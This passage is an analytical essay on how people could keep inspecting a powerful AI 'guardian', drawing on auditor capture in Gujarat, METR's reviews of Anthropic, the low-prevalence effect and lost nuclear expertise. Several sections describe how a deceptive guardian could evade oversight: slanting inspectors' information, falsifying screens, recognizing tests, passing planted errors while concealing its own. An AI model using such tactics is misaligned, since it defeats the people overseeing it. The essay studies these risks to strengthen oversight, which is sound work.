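People can sometimes catch shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two checkers both accept "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and also accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", both must be wrong about one of the claims. Suppose that in 100 pairs of opposite claims like these, both checkers accept the false claim in ten, and in six of those ten they accept the true claim too. Someone who couldn't do arithmetic could still be sure of at least six shared errors. In the other four, both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one, so that person couldn't tell their answers from correct ones.

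In the experiments, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' answers, depending on the set of claims. Gorbett and colleagues point out that a checker trained to be consistent rarely contradicts itself, however often it is wrong. A guardian would presumably keep its monitors consistent, so this method would work less well on them.

They also trained a program to take the claims that two models both accepted and rank them by how likely each was to be false. On material like its training data, it ranked a false claim above a true one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On unfamiliar material, the figure fell to between 64% and 66%. A guardian's worst mistakes could well involve situations unlike any that people had used for training.

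None of the models in these studies was trying to deceive anyone, and their errors were about topics such as trivia and film reviews. A guardian's monitors might share its design and training, and possibly its aims, so their errors could be much more closely correlated than those in the studies. However, a guardian with good aims could build monitors with different blind spots, which might make them more independent than today's models. This would protect people against the guardian's honest mistakes, but a guardian that was deceiving people would have no reason to build such monitors.

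### Auditors chosen by the plants they audited

Human inspectors can all be wrong, even when they know enough to be right, if the people they inspect choose and pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed technical qualifications, could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

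Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but visiting a typical plant in the study three times and analyzing the samples would have cost around 40,000. The low price suggested that auditors often weren't taking all the samples. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

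Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half stayed under the old system. The researchers assigned each of the others an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closest to the colleges'.

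Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges reported that only 19% were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The colleges found that about 44% of readings should have been over it. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, they disclosed only about a third of the violations.

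The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one, so better auditors were not the main reason for the improvement. The new system also led plants to cut pollution, which was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions.

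Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that some of the changes would probably fail alone. For example, repeated readings do little if plants can still choose lenient auditors, and higher fees do little if nobody checks the work.

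This is strong evidence that observers can share an error because of who employs them, even when they have instruments and know how to use them. A guardian that appointed, paid and could dismiss its inspectors would put them in a similar position. Even without orders, inspectors could start to lie once they noticed that colleagues who reported problems lost their posts.

The remedy is harder to apply to a guardian, because in Gujarat the researchers, the central fund and the colleges were all outside the plants' control. If a guardian ran the lottery that assigned inspectors, owned the fund and trained the people who repeated the readings, the same reform could change nothing. People would need to run the lottery themselves and keep the choice of sites secret until the visit. They might not have to repeat many readings, since a 20% chance of a check was enough in Gujarat when combined with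 the other reforms.

The colleges could also measure the same chemicals in the same places as the auditors. People could check grain stores and disease counts the same way. There is no obvious way to check an inspector's opinion that the guardian still understands its mandate, because a second inspector could offer only another opinion.

The plants presumably cleaned up because accurate reports exposed them to penalties. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants. A guardian would face no such regulator, so honest inspections might reveal to people that it was failing without making it behave better.

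### Persuading the inspectors

A guardian could also influence inspectors it neither appointed nor paid, by arguing openly for a decision or by slanting everything it told them over many years.

Unnoticed influence would be hard to guard against, and even a weak effect could add up. Suppose slanted explanations lowered inspectors' chance of catching a failure by 1 percentage point each year. If they caught 50% of failures at first, they would catch only 30% after twenty years, although no single year's decline would stand out.

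The effect might instead level off or fade, especially if inspectors had other sources of information. Somebody who uses a chatbot today can still read newspapers and argue with friends who have never used it, but people under a guardian might find its views in everything they read.

If the guardian argued openly, people could at least see its arguments and keep a record of them. They might not want to ban such arguments, because a sound guardian should be able to explain why a decision that looks wrong is right. But this becomes a problem if the guardian can argue equally well for decisions that are wrong.

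Suppose an inspector raises an alarm in 50% of failures and 5% of sound cases. The guardian then starts speaking to the inspector before each alarm goes out, and talks the inspector out of 80% of them whether or not it has failed. The inspector now raises an alarm in 10% of failures and 1% of sound cases. An alarm is still ten times as likely in a failure as in a sound case, so by the likelihood-ratio test it is as informative as before. But 90% of failures now raise no alarm, and the inspector's silence has become almost useless as evidence that the guardian is sound.

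If the guardian gave ten inspectors the same persuasive argument, the argument would be a common cause of their conclusions, like the faulty data feed. Inspectors could limit the damage by writing down their judgments beforehand and publishing both those judgments and any later changes. Some could also avoid talking to the guardian. They would miss good explanations and raise more false alarms, but the guardian could not silence every inspector with one clever argument.

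How well persuasion worked would depend partly on how clear the evidence was. An inspector who has seen that a granary is empty would probably be harder to persuade than one who has to judge whether a new restriction on chemistry lessons is reasonable.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators of AI companies already depend on the companies they examine. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's case that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, using drafts the company supplied. A year later, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. They again relied on the company's own account, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

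The evaluators' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they criticized how it had reached its conclusion. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So the evaluators still published criticism that the company might not have welcomed, even though they depended on it for both information and permission.

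Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic also began its own argument by claiming that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Nobody could offer this reassurance about a guardian, which would be far more capable than the people inspecting it. If the inspectors' other evidence were as weak as Jurkovic and colleagues judged Anthropic's to be, the inspectors could not honestly tell people that the guardian was safe.

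In the same month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. It said it could not publish all the relevant evidence, because some would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive, so evaluators would see the evidence on the public's behalf. Anthropic said evaluators should have expertise in how AI tests can go wrong, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally.

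Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

Better access can produce more pointed findings. METR had a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other unpublished data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not easily have made that kind of judgment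 from public documents.

Readers then had to take much of METR's judgment on trust. In its accompanying assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company, METR said that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to interpret it. When evidence is ambiguous, a reader who sees only the conclusion can't tell whether another competent person would have reached it.

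In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. She accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust the evaluators' judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can work out which evaluators are competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. Anyone with the necessary skill can then check the work, so each inspector doesn't need another inspector appointed to check it. Publication doesn't help with evidence that the evaluators never saw, or that even a sound guardian would have to keep secret.

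Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also thinks METR has too few staff. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

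The critical findings in the October review are evidence that METR's work has value despite its social ties. The ties may still have an effect, since nobody knows what a more distant evaluator would have found. The experiment in Gujarat suggests a way to find out. Companies could pay into a common fund, an outside body could assign evaluators by lottery, and a second team could repeat a random sample of the work. If the second team regularly found more problems, the difference would measure how lenient the first had been.

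The objection about authority applies much more strongly to a guardian. Anthropic can end METR's access, but it has publicly promised that access and signed an agreement with the US government to work with outside evaluators, so it would face consequences for breaking those promises. People might obtain similar promises from a guardian before it took power, but nobody could enforce them afterwards.

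Evaluators who use a company's equipment depend on it to show them accurate data. To mislead them, someone at an ordinary company would have to falsify the records and keep colleagues quiet. A guardian could alter every screen in the building by itself. Its inspectors would learn more inside its facilities than outside, but some would need to bring their own instruments and compare the readings with those on the screens.

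## Whether watchful institutions outlast long periods without failure

Inspectors with their own instruments would help only if people kept employing them, and a successful guardian might give them nothing to find for generations. Suppose a guardian has a 0.1% chance of failing in any given year. Its inspectors detect 90% of failures, and in a year without one they have a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

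(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%

Over 200 years, the inspectors would raise about ten false alarms, and there is an 82% chance that the guardian would not fail in that time. If it didn't, most people would know the inspectorate as an office that had raised about ten alarms, all of them false.

Raising alarms more cautiously wouldn't solve this. These inspectors have a d′ of about 2.9, which is very good, but if they accepted false alarms in only 0.1% of years, they would catch about 43% of failures, and 70% of their alarms would still be false. Treating an alarm as a reason to look again would help more. If a second team with the original rates investigated and agreed, the chance of a real failure would rise to 24%, and a third team's agreement would raise it to 85%. However, all three teams would agree on only 73% of real failures, and these figures assume that the teams'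 errors are independent.

### How people miss what they seldom see

The calculation also assumes that inspectors keep detecting 90% of failures no matter how rarely they occur, but experiments suggest they might not. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets in a visual search when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

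Experts also tend to miss rare targets in their real jobs. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same mammograms in a laboratory, where half of the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than how common cancer was. But the radiologists did worse when they thought real patients depended on them, so low motivation is an unlikely explanation.

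When targets are rare, people seem mainly to become more reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift toward answering "absent" when targets were rare, but no reliable change in d′, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so publication bias may exaggerate the average. If the same is true of people who inspect a guardian, they could lose the habit of raising alarms while keeping the skill of spotting failures, and a habit is probably easier to restore than a skill.

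Few of those studies tested targets that appeared less than 1% of the time, though, and a guardian's failures could be much rarer. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, and each uneventful year under a guardian might have a similar effect. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks err in the other direction, broadening a category as examples of it become rarer. Inspectors judging something as vague as whether the guardian had misread its mandate might therefore start objecting to harmless decisions.

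### The material that the United States had trouble making again

Institutions can also lose technical knowledge after they stop using it. Fogbank is a classified material in some US nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, then closed and dismantled the plant. In 2000 it began a program to refurbish the W76 warhead, which required more Fogbank. By then, the responsible agency had few records of the process, and almost everyone with expertise in it had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

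The agency knew that this was one of the program's highest risks. It planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead came a year behind schedule, and the trouble cost $69 million, including $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby, partly to maintain its technicians' skills. The agency had set aside an easier substitute in 2000 because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Yet in its own review of another warhead program, it concluded that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

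The agency disputed GAO's account. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied losing the knowledge but conceded that the work was harder because experienced staff had left. The Center argued that the audit showed mismanagement rather than a lack of expertise. Both explanations could be partly right, because the late opening left less time to relearn a process that few people remembered.

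Good records help preserve knowledge. According to an article quoted in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical documents. Workers at Rocky Flats, another closed plant, recorded in detail how they made the plutonium cores of warheads, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that those records still inform its decisions decades later.

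The same audit also describes a failure of checking, which is a different skill from making a material. The Air Force was supposed to oversee the refurbishment of the B61 bomb and had an officer in charge of doing so, but its officials told GAO that the officer lacked the necessary technical and managerial expertise. The Air Force did not object to missing tests until most of the testing was over and full production was about to begin.

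The agency eventually made usable Fogbank. It knew exactly what it was trying to recover, and it had a pilot plant and several national laboratories. People who discovered that a guardian had failed might have none of these advantages. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that organizations often expect human ability to return by itself once they withdraw an AI system, but offers no original data on whether this happens.

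### Rules that keep rarely used skills alive

US regulators have long had to keep people ready for emergencies that seldom happen, and Gan and Gan describe some of their practice rules for reactor operators and airline pilots. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practice specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

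Rules like these can survive uneventful years because they don't depend on anyone noticing a decline. An operator who misses too many shifts loses active status even if the plant has never had an accident. But the rules count activity, and Gan and Gan point out that nobody has yet measured how requiring people to keep a certain level of skill would affect their ability to detect errors over the long run.

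Advising people to practice a skill is weaker than requiring it. In 2013 the US aviation regulator, concerned about an increase in handling errors, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. In 2016 a government audit found that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. The regulator also had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use automation stayed proficient without it. If a guardian's founders only urged people to keep practicing, a century later nobody might be able to tell whether they had.

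Airport security tests its screeners during their ordinary work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system many countries require, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveler's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test, and one whose monthly score is too low has to retrain.

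Planted targets may also keep people alert. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students searched for rare letters on a screen, and planted examples raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and planting only Ts made them no better at finding Os. People inspecting a guardian might therefore get better at finding the kinds of errors somebody had thought to plant, but no better at finding other kinds. The same limit applies to practice on the small mistakes a sound guardian would presumably still make. Catching mistaken harvest forecasts, for example, might do little to prepare people to detect a hidden change in the guardian's aims.

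Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, are more doubtful about planted targets. They compared having two people examine every image with having one person do it and spend the time saved on planted targets. Planting made people more willing to report a target, which raised both detection and false alarms, but it did not convincingly improve their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′). They also note that the benefit of brief practice wears off within a few dozen images. An annual test can therefore measure a skill, but it probably won't keep anyone alert for the rest of the year.

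### How large the reserve must be

A practice rule needs a target. Gan and Gan call the skill that people hold before they need it a reserve, and they calculate how large it must be if retraining takes time. Suppose people need a skill of 1 to catch enough errors, they lose 10% of their skill each period, and new training first contributes four periods after the trouble begins. If they start with exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 while they wait. To have 1 left in the last of those periods, they must start with

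1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

In general, the starting amount is the requirement divided by qᴸ⁻¹, where q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training counts. The table applies this formula to other rates and delays.

| Periods before new training counts | 5% lost per period | 10% lost per period | 15% lost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.37 | 1.63 |
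| 10 | 1.59 | 2.58 | 4.32 |
| 20 | 2.65 | 7.40 | 21.93 |

Skill here means the amount that training adds to the square of d′. In Gan and Gan's example, people need a skill of 2.46 to catch half of all errors unaided with a 5% false-alarm rate. If they lose 10% of that skill each period, they would have to start by catching about 60% of errors to be sure of still catching half after a four-period delay. With a 20-period delay, they would have to start at 99.6%, which is hardly realistic.

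Delays could easily be long under a guardian, since people might first have to train new teachers. A silent failure would lengthen them further. If the guardian had been training the inspectors and its teaching became useless five periods before anyone noticed, skill would decline for eight periods instead of three, and the reserve would have to be 2.32. People who run the training themselves need a smaller reserve, because new inspectors keep qualifying whatever happens to the guardian. Keeping up that training is probably more achievable than building an enormous reserve.

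### Testing the reserve

Certificates and hours of practice don't show how skilled people are. Gan and Gan propose having people judge unfamiliar cases without the automated checker. Some cases would contain planted errors, and independent experts would have confirmed that the others are sound. The testers would calculate d′ from both detections and false alarms, square it, and subtract the squared d′ of people without the special training.

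For example, inspectors who catch 50% of planted errors with a 5% false-alarm rate have a d′ of 1.645, or 2.71 when squared. If untrained people have a squared d′ of 0.25, training has given the inspectors a skill of 2.46. To catch 90% at the same false-alarm rate, they would need a skill of 8.31, more than three times as much.

Small tests are imprecise. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the squared score has a standard error of about 0.8. That is small enough to distinguish these inspectors' 2.71 from the 8.56 that a 90% target requires, but too large to detect the 0.37 they would lose in one period at 15% decay. To see a gradual decline, people would have to pool results from many inspectors or wait several periods.

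The testers could give the automated checker the same cases. If its d′ fell on new cases drawn from current work, they would detect a failure that no one had reported. This could expose a guardian whose judgment had worsened, but one with hidden aims could recognize the test and answer correctly.

### Why a fixed minimum can cost more

An organization that minimizes its expected costs gives little weight to an unlikely breakdown of its machine checker. A fixed minimum level of skill applies however unlikely the breakdown is, so it can require more skill than the organization would choose to keep. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of a rule that the organization must always be able to catch at least half of errors if the checker fails. With the two weaker checkers in their model, the rule adds no cost, because the organization would keep that much skill anyway. With the strongest, it raises the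 cost per period from 0.701 to 0.807, or about 15%. That is still less than the 1.203 per period with the middle checker, so the organization is better off with the strongest checker even under the rule.

With this rule, people also don't have to estimate how often the checker will fail. This helps considerably under a guardian, because after two hundred years without a failure, people still couldn't tell whether the yearly risk was 0.1% or 0.001%. A guardian would go that long without failing 82% of the time at the first risk and almost always at the second.

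Accepting more false alarms reduces the skill needed to catch errors. In the model, when the strongest checker first fails, its organization catches 21.5% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate and 50.6% at a 20% rate. People could accept the higher rate only when they already had a reason to doubt the guardian.

### Who would pay, and who would plant the errors

Somebody would have to pay the inspectors even in years when nothing went wrong. A government that expected the guardian to outlast its own term would bear little of the harm from a failure, so it would be tempted to save the money. Similarly, in the model, the 50% minimum with the strongest checker costs an organization an extra 0.190 per period if it bears only 30% of the harm, against 0.106 if it bears all of it. Founders could protect the inspectorate with an endowment set up before the guardian took power, but if the guardian later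 ran the economy, it would influence what the money could buy. Founders could also require people to serve by lottery, as on juries, although people who served for a few months would not become experts.

Planting errors would be harder than paying for them. Evans and colleagues had to invent patients' names and identity numbers, link them to the images, and keep the results out of the official records. If the guardian kept all the records, the testers would need its cooperation, and it would know which errors they had planted. An honest guardian could help a great deal. But a dishonest one could pass on every planted error while concealing its own, so that inspectors scored 90% on tests and caught none of the guardian's errors. It could also tell the worst inspectors which errors were planted, to keep them in their jobs.

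People could avoid some of this by planting errors in paper copies that the inspectors studied elsewhere. They could also create physical faults, such as emptying a granary that the records listed as full, and see whether the inspectors reported it. A guardian with worldwide surveillance might notice the emptying, but it could not hide the empty granary from an inspector standing inside. People could also pay the testers more for errors that the inspectors missed, which would encourage the testers to keep inventing new kinds and reduce the problem of errors no one had thought to test for.

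### Sensors and communities outside the guardian's services

Sensors built separately from the guardian could keep working through decades when few people were interested in its failures. Thermometers, river gauges and simple tests for contaminated water have everyday uses, so people would have other reasons to maintain them. People could use them to detect false records or an unreported outbreak, but not to learn how the guardian interpreted its mandate. They would also need to know how to repair and calibrate each one without the guardian's parts or instructions.

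A community that lived without the guardian's services could preserve skills as well as instruments. Its doctors and farmers would use their skills every day and suffer if they were bad at them, as Go professionals do. Its health could also be compared with everyone else's. Suppose a medicine that the guardian gives everyone else raises their yearly death rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. A community of 10,000 that doesn't take it would expect 100 deaths a year instead of 110, but chance alone typically moves that number by about 10, so one year of data wouldn't reliably reveal the difference. Over 20 years it would expect 2,000 deaths instead of 2,200, with chance variation of about 45, and the difference would be hard to dismiss. A community of a million could detect the difference within a year.

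Comparing a community that refused the guardian's medicine with the rest of the population would rarely give a clear result. People in the community would probably die younger for lack of the guardian's good treatments, which could hide the harm done by a bad one. Sudden changes in the gap between the two populations would be more informative than its size. The community would also have to accept those early deaths, including the deaths of children who had not chosen to live there. And it could not be entirely outside the guardian's control, because somebody could build a weapon there if the guardian ignored what happened.

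### The case against keeping watch

Whether the expense is worthwhile depends largely on whether people could act on a warning, since practice would prevent no disasters if they could do nothing about a failed guardian. Suppose practice raises the chance of detecting a failure from 20% to 70%, and a warning has a one-in-five chance of averting disaster. If the guardian has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, practice has a yearly chance of preventing a disaster of 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one in ten thousand. If people valued what they could lose at fifty years of world output, it would be worth spending up to 0.5% of annual output on practice.

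The inspectors could also be dangerous. People who can tell whether a pathogen laboratory is safe know a great deal about pathogens, and the argument for a guardian began with the fear that too many people would have such knowledge. If a reserve of 10,000 experts each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 1% a year, ten times the assumed risk that the guardian fails. The guardian could prevent most of these catastrophes by watching the experts closely, but the experts would then be less independent of it. People could reduce the danger by concentrating on skills that are hard to misuse, such as counting grain, tracing money and comparing old decisions with new ones.

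False alarms could do harm by weakening a guardian that works. The more a society needs its guardian, the stronger the evidence it should require before restricting it. Suppose people restrict the guardian for a month after every alarm. At the 5% false-alarm rate from the start of this section, false alarms would keep it restricted for an average of 0.4% of the time. If the world without its protection faces a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, these interruptions add a risk of about 0.004% a year. Detecting 90% of failures, with the same one-in-five chance that a warning helps, removes about 0.018% a year, so the inspectors make people safer overall. But if the unprotected world faces a 10% yearly chance, the interruptions add about 0.042%, and people would be safer without the inspectors.

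If people restricted the guardian only after three independent teams agreed that it had failed, false alarms would interrupt its work about once in 8,000 years instead of once in 20, and the teams would still recognize 73% of failures. But if all three teams had learned from the same faulty textbook, one mistake could mislead them all, and false alarms could interrupt the guardian almost as often as with a single team.
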